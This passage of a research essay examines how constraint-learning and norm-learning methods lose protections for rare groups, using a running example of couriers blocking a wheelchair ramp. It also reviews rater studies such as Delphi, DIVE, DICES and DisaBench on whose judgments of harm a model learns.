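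Scobee and Sastry state this requirement and name relaxing it as future work. Until then, somebody has to remove the bad demonstrations first. A company that picks its best recordings by delivery time would keep the bad ones instead, because blocking the ramp makes a delivery faster.

A breach doesn't always remove the whole rule. Scobee and Sastry note that the algorithm may learn a less restrictive set of constraints. If all the breaches happened after dark and the state records daylight, the algorithm can still consider a ban on blocking the ramp by day. But if only half the encounters happen by day, q for this narrower rule is 1% and the gain drops to 0.016. The exceptions also fall wherever couriers found it convenient to break the rule.

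Demonstrators can breach a constraint by accident. Suppose a courier stops on a free ramp and a wheelchair user arrives while he is at the door. The recording shows a van on the ramp and somebody waiting, although he never chose to block her. McPherson and colleagues allow for such accidents with "chance constraints", which permit an action if its probability of leading to the forbidden state is within a limit. Their algorithm sets the limit just high enough to allow every risk the demonstrators took. If one step of the model covers the whole stop, and somebody arrives during 5% of stops on a free ramp, the limit is 5%. Stopping on an occupied ramp remains banned because it is certain to lead to the forbidden state.

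This is an improvement, but one courier who knowingly stops in front of a waiting wheelchair user has accepted a probability of 100%, which raises the limit to 100%, and the constraint no longer excludes anything. Even without such a courier, the 5% is a risk that the couriers were willing to impose on her, and the robot will impose it on her too.

A method can also treat the rule as a penalty rather than a ban. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to soft constraints, which are learned by the same kind of inference that recovers rewards. For the couriers, the penalty must bring the model's 80% down to the observed 10%. The odds of blocking then fall from 4:1 to 1:9, a factor of 36, and the natural logarithm of 36 is about 3.6. The couriers behave as if blocking the ramp added 3.6 minutes to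 the delivery.

At this address, a robot that always takes the best option under this penalty would behave better than the couriers, because it would never block the ramp to save 1.4 minutes. But where the next space is five minutes away, it would block the ramp every time. Because the couriers sometimes broke the rule, the learned penalty can be outweighed by a large enough time saving, and their impatience determined how large that saving must be.

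### Budgets counted per delivery

The soft constraints of Gaurav and colleagues only have to hold on average, so they can also miss a rare protection. Suppose that each blocked ramp has a constraint cost of 1 and the budget is 0.02 per delivery. The same budget would be strict for a rule about tram tracks, since the robot could break that rule in only one delivery out of 50. But the robot meets a waiting wheelchair user in just one delivery out of 50, so it can block the ramp every time and stay within the budget.

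Because the algorithm learns the cost, it could assign a higher one to blocking the ramp. This wouldn't change the couriers' average cost if they never block it. At a cost of 50, the robot could block the ramp in only one encounter out of 50 without exceeding its limit.

Many formulations don't allow this, because they cap the cost. The survey by Liu and colleagues defines costs as bounded, and one version it describes sets the cost at 1 minus the probability that the action is safe, which is at most 1. If the budget is at least the encounter rate times the maximum cost, training will not stop the robot from blocking the ramp. With a maximum cost of 1 and a budget of 0.02, this applies to anyone the couriers meet in 2% of deliveries or fewer.

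If the couriers block the ramp in 10% of encounters, they do so in 0.2% of deliveries. The cost of blocking can then rise only to 10, because at that point the couriers' own average cost reaches the budget. A robot that uses its whole budget on ramps will also block them in 0.2% of deliveries, or 10% of encounters. Even without an upper limit on the cost, the wheelchair user isn't guaranteed better treatment than the couriers gave her.

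She may get worse treatment, because all kinds of breach share one budget. Couriers spread their lapses over bus lanes, driveways and ramps. A program that maximises reward will use the budget where each unit saves the most time. If blocking a ramp saves 1.4 minutes and stopping in a bus lane saves half a minute, and both use the same amount of the budget, the robot will block ramps first.

### When the recordings contain no evidence

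At an encounter rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 recordings include no encounters. For a person whom couriers meet in one delivery out of a thousand, the chance is about the same with 1,000 recordings. The couriers' own behavior may also lower the rate, since a wheelchair user who often finds the ramp blocked may start using another street.

The demonstrator may encounter people waiting but have little reason to use the ramp. Suppose a loading bay outside the door is so much closer that the model gives the ramp a probability of only 5%. Even if somebody were waiting at every delivery, the gain would be 0.051, too small for the algorithm to add the rule. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reach a similar conclusion about their method, which looks for paths that would have served the demonstrator's objective better than the one taken. If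 the demonstrator wants the shortest path and walks in a straight line, no path is better and there is nothing to infer. Chou and colleagues also prove that their method can establish with certainty that a state is unsafe only if it lies within one step of the edge of the forbidden region.

This matters because the robot may need the ramp when the couriers did not. A courier on foot can lift a parcel over the kerb, but a robot on small wheels may have no other way onto the pavement. The couriers' recordings contain no examples of giving way at the ramp, because the couriers never had to compete for it.

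The state may also lack a feature for the waiting person. The algorithm can then express only a complete ban on stopping across the ramp, which couriers break in most deliveries. Their consideration for people who are waiting still changes the data slightly. If they take the other space in 20% of deliveries when nobody is waiting and always take it when somebody is, they take it in 21.6% overall, or about 216 times in 1,000 deliveries instead of 200. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, and nothing in the data connects the 16 extra stops with a wheelchair user.

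In all these cases the outcome depends on the default. The table assumes that any courier who did meet a wheelchair user gave way.

| What is missing from the recordings | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | The robot may block the ramp | The robot may not block the ramp, nor do anything else that nobody did while somebody was waiting |
| Temptation | The robot may block the ramp | The robot may not block the ramp, and may use the loading bay |
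| A feature for the waiting person | The robot may block the ramp | The robot may block the ramp |

The restrictive default protects the wheelchair user in two of the three cases, but it also forbids some acts that would help her. If the robot is already on the ramp when she arrives, and no recorded courier moved his van halfway through a delivery, the robot is not allowed to move either. If somebody has left a rental scooter lying across the ramp, the robot is not allowed to push it aside, because no recorded courier did so. The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* has this effect when its features count such acts, since no mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour contains an act that none of them did, whether it is blocking a ramp or clearing one.

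Some methods lie between the two defaults. Liu and colleagues' survey describes one, by Subramanian and colleagues, that takes a confidence level as input and returns a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. The constraint is strict when there are few demonstrations and loosens as more are added. This is better than a fixed default if the program's confidence about a situation depends on how many demonstrations include that situation. It would be worse if 10,000 deliveries to empty ramps also gave the program high confidence about occupied ones.

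### When the algorithm learns the rule

Suppose the company delivers to a hospital, where somebody is waiting at the ramp in 30% of deliveries, and a warden fines every courier who blocks it. The gain is 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48, nearly five times the threshold. Nobody breaks the rule, so no demonstration contradicts it. If the state records who is waiting, the algorithm adds the rule. The result depends on how often the couriers meet wheelchair users, rather than how many there are in the population.

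Away from the hospital, these conditions work against each other. If couriers meet more wheelchair users, the gain rises, but so does the number of chances for a courier to lapse. An encounter rate of 7% gives 70 encounters in 1,000 recordings. If couriers block the ramp in 1% of encounters, the chance that they never block it in those 70 is about even. If they block it in 10%, the chance is about one in 1,600. Similarly, when blocking the ramp would save couriers more time, their restraint is more informative, but it is less likely that all of them will show it.

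When people are strongly tempted to break a rule, they usually comply almost perfectly only if it is enforced. If a warden hands out fines, the rule is probably already written down, and the company could program it directly. The algorithm would be most useful for protections that rest on courtesy, which people rarely follow without exception.

### How much depends on the algorithm

The stopping rule causes most of the loss through rare encounters, because the recordings contain strong evidence for the give-way rule. Each encounter in which the courier gives way is five times as likely with the give-way rule as without it, so 20 encounters make the recordings 5 to the power of 20, or about 95 trillion, times as likely. The gain is small only because the KL divergence averages this evidence over all 1,000 deliveries, 980 of which have nothing to do with the rule. A Bayesian method that compared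 the two possibilities directly, starting from even odds, would favour the give-way rule by more than 3,000 to 1 after five encounters.

That seems a good reason to drop the threshold and use the total evidence, but doing so would also turn habits into prohibitions. Suppose couriers avoid a cobbled street because the van rattles, and the model, which doesn't account for the rattling, assigns a 2% probability to their using the street on each delivery. After 1,000 recordings with no trips down that street, adding a ban on it makes the recordings about 600 million times as likely. Total evidence grows with every recording, whether the model is missing a rule or just a preference. The threshold keeps out small errors of this kind, but it also keeps out the ramp rule, which looks like one of them.

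Chou and colleagues' method needs only one courier who gives way, since the ramp was the more efficient option and he didn't use it. The method doesn't count frequencies, so an encounter rate of 2% would not prevent it from working, provided that the recordings include at least one encounter. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, four demonstrations left 256 possible forbidden regions when the program only marked the demonstrated squares as safe, and three when it also used the more efficient paths that nobody took.

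But the method needs demonstrators who are close to optimal. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the driver's own path. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that the path was forbidden fell steadily to zero. By that standard, a path that would save 1.4 minutes on a ten-minute delivery is certainly forbidden. The same saving gives a probability of 70% on a 20-minute delivery and only 23% on an hour-long round, so the wheelchair user's protection would depend on the length of the courier's trip.

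The method also handles violations badly, because it marks everything a demonstrator did as safe. If one courier blocks an occupied ramp, blocking it counts as safe, so the program must forbid something else on the direct path to explain why the other couriers took detours. If everything on that path counts as safe, the problem has no solution. A rule that only some couriers follow has no obvious place in the method of Shah and colleagues either, since it infers shared constraints.

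Neural networks trained on recordings are harder to assess by hand. With the altered trajectories that Zhang and colleagues generate, a single encounter can provide evidence. But their training minimises an average over all recorded steps, and encounters in 2% of deliveries would contribute little to that average. A flexible network may learn the rule anyway, but it would still need a recording of a courier who was tempted not to give way and did so anyway.

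Methods that learn hard constraints from demonstrations they assume to be clean fail when couriers occasionally break the rule. A method that compares how often couriers block the ramp with how often they would without a rule is less affected. If they block it in 10% of encounters and use it in 80% of deliveries when nobody is waiting, the difference shows that they take her into account. But the penalty of 3.6 minutes improves the fit by an average of only 0.023 per delivery, so an engineer who requires a larger improvement from each new rule would leave the penalty out.

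A better algorithm can't help if the couriers take no account of her. Suppose they block the ramp in 80% of encounters, just as often as they use it when nobody is waiting. This could happen in a city with no rule against it, or in one where a rule gives her the right to the ramp but the couriers ignore it. The recordings from the two cities would be the same, so any method that learns only from them must give the same answer in both. The same holds if the recordings don't show who was waiting, or if no courier ever met her. The company would have to learn about the rule some other way, for instance by asking her.

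## Experiments with simulated demonstrators who differ

The calculation assumed that all couriers had the same task, the same goal and the same chance of lapsing. Real couriers drive different rounds, have different priorities and follow different rules. Most methods don't allow for such differences. In the summary table of the survey by Liu and colleagues, 14 of the 18 methods assume a single demonstrator. Researchers have tested the methods that do allow for differences almost entirely in simulation, where they choose the rules and can check whether a program has found them.

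### Ten tasks and one set of walls

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the demonstrators differed only in where they were going. Each was a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze of 10 by 10 squares, from one of two starting points on the left to one of ten goals in the right-hand column. The demonstrators knew where the walls were. The learning program trained in a version of the maze where it could walk through the walls, so it had to infer where they were from the demonstrators' detours.

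With demonstrations of a single task, the network marked all 36 wall squares correctly, but it also marked 15 of the 64 open squares as walls, including seven of the ten goals, because the demonstrators had no reason to go there. Trained on all ten tasks together, the network classified every square correctly. A square that looks forbidden when demonstrators head for the top right corner is revealed as open when others cross it on their way to the bottom right corner.

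Later work has kept this result's assumption that one true constraint lies behind all the tasks. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts the method of Kim and colleagues as a step towards functions that steer a robot away from unsafe states. Qadri and colleagues make the same assumption.

### What pooling takes away

Pooling works in the maze because every demonstrator respects every wall, and the algorithm relies on this. Before searching, it discards any constraint that the demonstrators of even one task break on average. This correctly removes an open square from the list of possible walls if one robot crosses it, but it would also remove a protection that one group of couriers ignores.

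Suppose the company pools 1,000 recordings from the hospital, where a warden enforces the rule and somebody is waiting in 30% of deliveries, with 1,000 from an ordinary district, where somebody is waiting in 2% of deliveries and couriers block the ramp in 10% of those encounters. From the hospital recordings alone, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm learns the rule. Somebody is waiting in 16% of the pooled recordings, which would still be enough to learn the rule if nobody broke it. But there is an 88% chance that the ordinary district's recordings include at least one breach, and a single breach makes the algorithm discard the rule.

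A method that learns hard constraints from pooled demonstrators therefore learns only the rules that all of them obey. A method that learns a penalty arrives at a compromise that depends on the mix of demonstrations. In this example, the pooled couriers block the ramp in about 2 of 320 encounters, which corresponds to a penalty of 6.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the ordinary district alone. Pooling helps the wheelchair user here because the hospital supplies most of the encounters. If the ordinary district supplied most of them, the penalty would fall towards 3.6 minutes.

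The company could instead learn a constraint from each group separately and keep every prohibition that any group follows. That would preserve the ramp rule, but it would also turn each group's habits into prohibitions for everybody. Kim and colleagues tried something like this in the maze. They trained a separate network on each of the ten tasks and took the highest output for each square. The combined map closed 33 of the 64 open squares. Averaging the outputs closed 16, about as many as a single task had.

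No way of combining the groups solves this from behaviour alone. If one group avoids a place that another enters, the first group may be following a rule that the second ignores, or it may have had no reason to go there. The maze has only the second kind of disagreement, so dropping the prohibition is always right there, but it is wrong at the ramp.

The proofs have a similar gap because they only limit the average over tasks. Kim and colleagues show that if the tasks are a large enough random sample, a robot trained under the learned constraint will, on average over tasks, break the true rule hardly more than the demonstrators did. If each delivery is a task, a robot that blocks the ramp in front of every waiting wheelchair user adds only 0.02 breaches per delivery to that average. A smaller error can be guaranteed, but the number of tasks required grows with the inverse square of the error,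 so giving the same guarantee to a group that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many tasks.

### Different tastes

Shah and colleagues simulated two types of demonstrator on a six-by-six grid, one who prefers grass and one who prefers rocks, and generated ten walks for each. Neither could enter the water. They shuffled the 20 walks, removed the labels and gave them to the program with only the number of types.

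The program estimates the probability that each walk came from each type. It uses these probabilities to update its estimate of what each type likes, adds constraints that apply to both types, and repeats. Only a square that neither type visited can become a constraint. The program correctly marked the water as a constraint, but it also marked some ordinary squares that nobody had happened to enter.

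Shah and colleagues tested whether sorting walkers by taste mattered by comparing this program with one that assumed a single type, using 50 different sets of walks. With two types, the program found 95.5% of the forbidden squares, and 86.9% of its marks were correct. With one type, it found 93.5%, and 85.7% of its marks were correct. These differences are small compared with the variation between sets of walks. Sorting barely changed the learned rules, probably because the water was off limits to both types and so stood out either way.

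They call the choice of stopping threshold arguably the most critical step and suggest values from 0.01 to 2. The comparison used 0.05, so the program would miss the ramp rule, whose gain is only 0.032. It could learn the rule at 0.01, but in their tests the lower thresholds produced more false constraints than the highest one.

A protection that only some people follow raises a different problem. The constraints apply to everybody, so the program can represent differences between the types only as differences in preferences. If one type of courier gives way at the ramp and another doesn't, the program may record that the first type prefers to keep ramps clear. A company that adopts the learned constraints but supplies its own preferences, such as speed, would then discard this courtesy along with the couriers' preferences about scenery.

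Shah and colleagues suggest using the method in cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but differ in how much they will endure to live longer. If a drug is dangerous for patients with weak kidneys but safe for the rest, the program can learn that limit only if the records include kidney function.

### Different limits for different demonstrators

*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to addressing whose rules a program learns, because its demonstrators obey different constraints. The paper gives the example of trucks and cars, which should keep different distances from the vehicle ahead. Traffic recordings often don't include the type of each vehicle, so the program has to infer that too.

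For each type, the program estimates how often a demonstrator of that type would be in each state and take each action there. It assigns each recorded run to the type that makes the run most probable. For each type, it then learns a constraint network from the assigned runs, much as in the method of Anwar and colleagues, and trains a behaviour under that constraint. During training, it also rewards each behaviour for resembling its own type and differing from the others. The program repeats these steps until the trained behaviours match the recordings.

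Qiao and colleagues judge whole runs because two drivers may do the same thing at most moments and differ at only a few. They also treat all types of demonstrator as equally likely before looking at a run, so a type is not at a disadvantage in the sorting just because it is rare.

On 7-by-7 grids with two or three types of demonstrator, the methods without sorting recovered the constraints of only one type. Qiao and colleagues then tested simulated robots of two types with opposite limits. For example, one type of "half-cheetah" robot was not allowed to go more than three units behind the start, and the other was not allowed to go more than three units ahead. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the trained programs broke each type's limit.

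| Simulated robot | One constraint for everybody | A constraint for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Ant | 0 and 67 | 0 and 0 |
| Swimmer | 79 and 100 | 55 and 28 |
| Walker | 100 and 100 | 31 and 25 |

These figures are averages over only three training runs, and some vary a great deal between runs. Even so, sorting clearly helped, and the middle column is the closest thing to a published measurement of how much pooling worsens the results. If the robots that run forward pass through the area off limits to the others, and vice versa, the pooled recordings contain no limit that all the robots respect. A single program could obey both of the half-cheetah's limits by staying in the strip between them, but nothing in the recordings would train it to do so.

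The program's sorting also recovered when Qiao and colleagues deliberately gave 20% of the demonstrations the wrong type at the start of training. In a driving simulator built from recordings of German motorway traffic, they used one type of car that kept at least 20 m from other cars and another that kept at least 40 m. The trained program reproduced both types, and its cars of the second type mostly stayed more than 40 m away. The researchers call these results preliminary.

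### Limits on actors and protections for people

Sorting drivers into cars and trucks can recover a rule that limits one type of actor, such as a requirement that trucks keep 40 m from the vehicle ahead, because truck drivers behave differently from car drivers. It does not help with a rule that protects one type of person, such as a requirement that everybody keep 40 m behind a motorcycle, because that rule binds both kinds of driver equally. To learn the second rule, the program needs a record of what kind of vehicle is ahead, and drivers who keep their distance from motorcycles.

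Qiao and colleagues' network gives the probability that an action in a given state is safe for an actor of a given type. It accounts for the type of person who suffers the consequences only if the state includes that information. Their simulations also let only one actor move at a time, so demonstrators cannot get in each other's way. They list this lack of interaction as a limitation.

The method might separate couriers who give way at the ramp from those who don't. It would then infer a ban on blocking an occupied ramp for the first type but not for the second. This is more useful than pooling, because the engineer can see that some couriers follow a rule that others ignore, and can ask them why. But the method only describes what each type refrains from doing, and the recordings don't determine which type the robot should behave like. If most couriers block the ramp, an engineer who picks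 the most common type will have a robot that blocks it too.

The method may not find these two types. Considerate and inconsiderate couriers behave alike when nobody is waiting at the ramp, which is the case in 98% of deliveries. A program dividing 1,000 unlabelled deliveries into two types would probably separate vans from bicycles, or day from night. The company could avoid this by recording who made each delivery. Over 1,000 deliveries, a courier meets about 20 people waiting at the ramp, which is enough to easily tell someone who always gives way from someone who blocks the ramp 16 times out of 20.

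Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, also handle several kinds of constraint at once and demonstrators who behave in different ways. They still aim for a program that complies with the constraints the demonstrations show, so they take the demonstrators as the standard.

### Rules that depend on who is there

A protection usually applies only in certain situations. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, open with the example of a household robot that can enter the kitchen freely but should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom, where somebody may be present. Their experiments involve a robot waiter at a cocktail party and a car that supplies a marathon runner, not the bathroom example.

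The robot waiter has to cross a room of 15 by 15 squares to the kitchen. It should first go to the nearest guest who wants a drink or a snack, and if no one does, it should keep out of the guests' way. The supply car should meet the runner at a station when the runner needs a break and stay away from the station when the runner is passing through. For each scenario, Guo and colleagues generated 500 demonstrations by simulated experts who always followed these rules.

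If the description of the state includes whether each guest wants something, the number of combinations doubles with every guest. Five guests give 32 combinations and ten give 1,024, and the program would have to plan for each of them in every square. This is one reason why an engineer might leave a waiting wheelchair user out of the state. Guo and colleagues separate the task from the context. Each norm has its own reward function over positions in the room, and a small neural network scores how relevant each norm is in the current context. The computing time then grows in proportion to the number of guests.

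With only one guest, the new method and three older ones all learned to serve the guest whenever needed. With the runner, two older methods never learned to stay away when they should have. With five supply stations, the one older method that was fast enough to compare helped the runner less often than the new method did and failed to learn the difference between helping and keeping away.

The result is encouraging because the robot learned to adapt to what somebody else needed, which is the kind of rule it would need at the ramp. But every guest in the simulation wants something in every run, so no guest's needs are rare, and the experts never ignore anyone. Guo and colleagues also assume that the robot's actions don't affect the context. That assumption fails at the ramp if blocking it drives wheelchair users away. Finally, the norms are rewards rather than prohibitions, and a robot that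 blends them can trade one off against another.

### When each example shows too little

Even a demonstrator who applies a rule for the sake of others may show too little of it for a program to work out the rule. Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Learning to Generate Fair Clusters from Demonstrations*, study this problem in clustering, which means dividing records into groups of similar ones. An expert has a fairness rule in mind, such as that each group must contain a balanced mix of people, and sorts a few records at a time. The program has to infer the rule from these examples.

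Their example has three red and three blue people. The expert's balanced solution puts two reds and two blues in one group and one of each colour in the other. Suppose the expert demonstrates by sorting only the three reds, two into one group and one into the other. Each group then has a single colour, so a program that learns from this demonstration alone infers that groups must not mix colours, the opposite of the expert's rule.

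Galhotra and colleagues avoid this by combining the examples before inferring anything. Their algorithm merges groups from different examples, joining those with the most similar members, until it has the right number of groups. It then estimates how strict each candidate rule must be to fit, clusters the whole dataset under each one, and picks the rule whose result agrees best with the expert's examples.

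The experiments used records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, records of people's incomes, and crime figures for US communities. Each example contained five randomly chosen records, and the algorithm received fewer than 30 examples per dataset. It recovered the right rule and the right strictness in every test. A program that treated each example separately found neither of the two fairness rules, though it did find a rule requiring groups of similar members. Merging the examples at random also mostly failed. Trying every possible rule worked but took more than a hundred times as long on the bank and income data.

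Pooling helps here because all the examples come from one expert who applies one rule, which isn't true of the couriers. The program also chooses from a short list of candidates, so somebody must already have thought of the right one. The theory assumes that the expert picks records at random. Galhotra and colleagues note that if the examples favour one cluster, the program may need more examples to get the other clusters right.

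The bank test required a share between 49% and 51%, so the people the rule concerned were not a small minority. A small group would be hard to see even with random examples. If a group made up 2% of the records, 24 examples of five records each would include about two of its members. Only about one example in 260 would contain two members together, so the expert would almost never show directly whether they belong together.

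### Helping the worst-off

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, object to learning norms from existing behaviour at all. If people already treat somebody badly, a program that learns from them risks continuing that treatment. They include Guo and colleagues' method among those that derive what ought to happen from what does happen.

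RAWL·E applies an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that an unequal society should give priority to those who benefit least. Four simulated agents gather berries, lose health over time, and die when it runs out. In one scenario the agents have plots with different numbers of berries, and in the other some berries are visible only to tall agents and others only to short ones. Agents can throw berries to one another. Each agent receives a bonus of 0.4 for improving the position of whoever is worst off, and loses 0.4 if it could have done so but did not.

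The program stores a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents repeat it. With the bonus, agents more often established norms of sharing, such as throwing a berry to a neighbour in poor condition when they are healthy and have berries to spare. In the scenario with unequal plots, the well-being of the worst-off agent, measured as the number of days it had left to live, averaged 10.8 with the bonus and 7.2 without it. Total well-being rose from 51.5 to 59.8. The worst-off agent also ate slightly more berries, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the societies survived only marginally longer.

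A society can therefore learn better norms if its members care about the worst-off, and helping them need not come at the expense of the rest. This setting is much easier than the ramp, though, because every agent can see how well the others are doing, whereas a recording of deliveries contains no measure of the wheelchair user's well-being. With four agents, the 90% rule requires all four to repeat a behaviour, so any one of them can keep it from becoming a norm. In a society of 50, a norm would need only 45, and the other five could be the people it harms. Woodgate and colleagues did not vary the number of agents.

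Helping the worst-off is also different from respecting a protection. If the courier were worse off than the wheelchair user, the bonus could reward him for blocking her ramp, even though her claim to use it does not depend on which of them is worse off. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that putting ethics into the reward places different aims on a single scale and so allows trade-offs between them. They suggest combining their approach with explicit bans on unethical outcomes.

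### The experiment that is missing

None of the six experiments varied the size of a group that is protected by a rule but absent from the demonstrators. The rules about walls, water and the robots' limits don't protect any particular group. Guo and colleagues varied the number of guests, but every guest was owed the same service. In RAWL·E, the agents that set the norms also live under them.

The usual way of scoring these methods would also hide the problem. Qiao and colleagues measure the share of runs in which a program breaks a limit. A robot that never gives way at the ramp would break the rule in at most 2% of its runs and look far better than their sorted swimmer, which broke its limits in 28% and 55%, so a test of minority protections has to measure breaches per encounter.

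A suitable experiment would simulate couriers on a grid with a ramp, and would vary the following conditions independently.

| Condition | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Share of deliveries in which somebody is waiting | 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 50% |
| How often couriers block the ramp in front of somebody | never, 1%, 10%, as often as when nobody is waiting |
| Who blocks it | all couriers now and then, or one group of couriers regularly |
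| The waiting person in the state | recorded, not recorded |

The researchers would control how considerate the simulated courier is by giving him a fixed reluctance to cause the harm, with no penalty for the harm itself. After training, they would put the robot in front of an occupied ramp many times and count how often it gives way. They would also count how many harmless acts it refuses, because a robot could avoid all harm by never moving. For comparison, the same couriers would obey the rule about tram tracks, which applies at every address.

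According to the earlier calculation, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm should learn the ramp rule only at encounter rates of 10% and 50%, and only if no recorded courier breaks it. For neural networks, and for methods that sort demonstrators, nobody can work out the result by hand. The simulations would take little computing time. Shah and colleagues report that their program needed less than five seconds on a laptop for a 10-by-10 grid.

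The researchers should also keep the number of encounters fixed while changing their share, for example by comparing 20 encounters in 40 deliveries with 20 in 1,000. If a method learns the rule from the smaller set but not the larger one, the ordinary deliveries outweigh the encounters, and the researchers should give the encounters more weight. If it misses the rule in both, 20 encounters are too few, and the company needs to record more.

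## Studies of whose judgments of wrongdoing a model learns

Simulated demonstrators follow rules that researchers wrote, so they can't show which rules real people would supply. Other researchers study real people's judgments by showing raters, usually paid online workers, a sentence, an image or a chatbot's reply and asking whether it is wrong or harmful. Engineers use the answers, called labels, to train and test models. Because raters state their judgments, researchers don't have to infer them from the detours a demonstrator takes, and they can see which raters disagree.

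### Delphi and the rights test

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a language model called Delphi to predict moral judgments of everyday situations. The 1.7 million judgments in its training data came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi classifies "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. On situations outside the training data, its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the crowdworkers, so learning a prejudice they share would raise it.

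Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard that did not come from crowdworkers. They wrote 38 statements about rights, such as the right to equal pay, and combined each with 213 identities, such as women or homeless people, to produce 8,094 statements. They assumed that everybody has all of these rights and counted every disagreement by Delphi as a failure.

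Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, but much more often for some groups than for others. The rate was 6.07% for identities defined by socioeconomic status, almost five times the overall rate. Poor, homeless and lower-class people fared worst, although Delphi also denied some rights to the wealthy. The rate was 2.96% for continents of origin and 1.81% for countries of origin, including North Korea and Iran. Delphi had no failures for gender or sexual orientation.

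The test doesn't show why these groups fared worse. Poor people are not a small minority, so being outnumbered probably doesn't fully explain this. The underlying language model had also learned from other text before Jiang and colleagues trained it on crowdworkers' judgments, and the test can't separate the effects of the two.

When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right" in the statements, the failure rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. They see this as a tension between the world as it is and an ideal world. North Koreans are denied many of these rights in practice, so "have the right" can read as a false description of their lives. Recordings of behaviour resemble that first wording because they show only what happens.

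### What retraining changed

Jiang and colleagues then collected 78,131 questions that the public had typed into an online demonstration of Delphi. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other social identities. At least three crowdworkers checked Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Delphi+, a new model also trained on these corrections, failed on 0.7% of the original statements and 0.1% of those with "should".

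Crowdworkers again supplied the corrections, so the failures roughly halved because of a different selection of questions, with the same standard of right and wrong. Like staging extra deliveries with somebody waiting at the ramp, this approach depends on somebody first suspecting that a group is losing out. In Delphi's case, the public found many of the errors by trying to provoke them.

The researchers also tried adding ten moral principles from outside the data, such as "do not kill", which they took from the philosopher Bernard Gert. They wrote a program that combines these principles with Delphi's judgments of an act and its parts, drops the judgments that conflict most with the rest, and takes a majority vote among those that remain. This raised accuracy on difficult, morally charged questions by 3.7% and lowered it on ordinary ones by 2.0%. The principles helped most where the crowd's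 examples were a poor guide. But each principle is one vote among several, so a protection added in this way could still be outvoted.

### Thirty groups rate the same images

Delphi's training data combined the judgments of many people, so the rights test can't show how the raters differed. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied differences among raters in *Whose View of Safety?*, using a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 raters in the United States and the United Kingdom, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Most raters saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, each with the prompt used to generate it. They scored each image from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

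| Raters | Average harm to themselves | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

These differences are real but modest. When raters score harm to themselves, a randomly chosen Black rater has a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest age group compared with the oldest.

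Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. White raters' average estimate of the harm to others, 1.15, was close to Black raters' average for themselves, 1.20. Perhaps people can account for others' greater sensitivity when asked. But these are averages, so they don't show whether White raters expected harm from the same images that Black raters found harmful.

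Developers often collect only three to five ratings per item and average them. To test how this affects differences between groups, Rastogi and colleagues drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everybody else, and compared each average with a threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two panels disagreed in at least half the draws. Among 450 images that might show bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that everybody else passed. A mixed panel of five would usually contain only one or two members of any such group, and would probably pass many of those images too.

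The researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary collection. DIVE also provides little evidence about harms to people such as the wheelchair user, because only 10 of the 1,000 prompts contained a term related to disability.

In *DisaBench* (2026), four raters judged prompts about disability, and each gave the highest scores to the categories closest to their own experience of disability. They disagreed on whether the model's response was harmful in 143 of 525 cases. A fifth rater settled these disputes and judged 57 of the responses harmful, which brought the total number of harmful responses to about 124. An engineer who kept only the cases on which raters agreed would have discarded almost half of the harmful ones.

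With so few raters, the exact figures may not carry over to other panels, and the fifth rater's verdict was one person's opinion. Still, the pattern suggests that consulting disabled people in general may not be enough to protect wheelchair users, since someone who is deaf or has a chronic illness may not notice a blocked ramp either.

### What a majority vote removes

Researchers building older datasets often kept only the majority's label. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) helped change this in *DICES Dataset* by publishing every rating along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. In the more balanced of their two sets of ratings, 123 people in the United States each rated 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for careless work.

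The majority's label differed from that of an in-house safety expert for 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Only a third of all ratings were "unsafe", so a rule that flags a conversation only when a majority objects will miss much of what worries a minority. The expert isn't necessarily right every time, though. The expert considered it safe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of contradicting a harmful claim, but some raters objected, and their objection seems reasonable.

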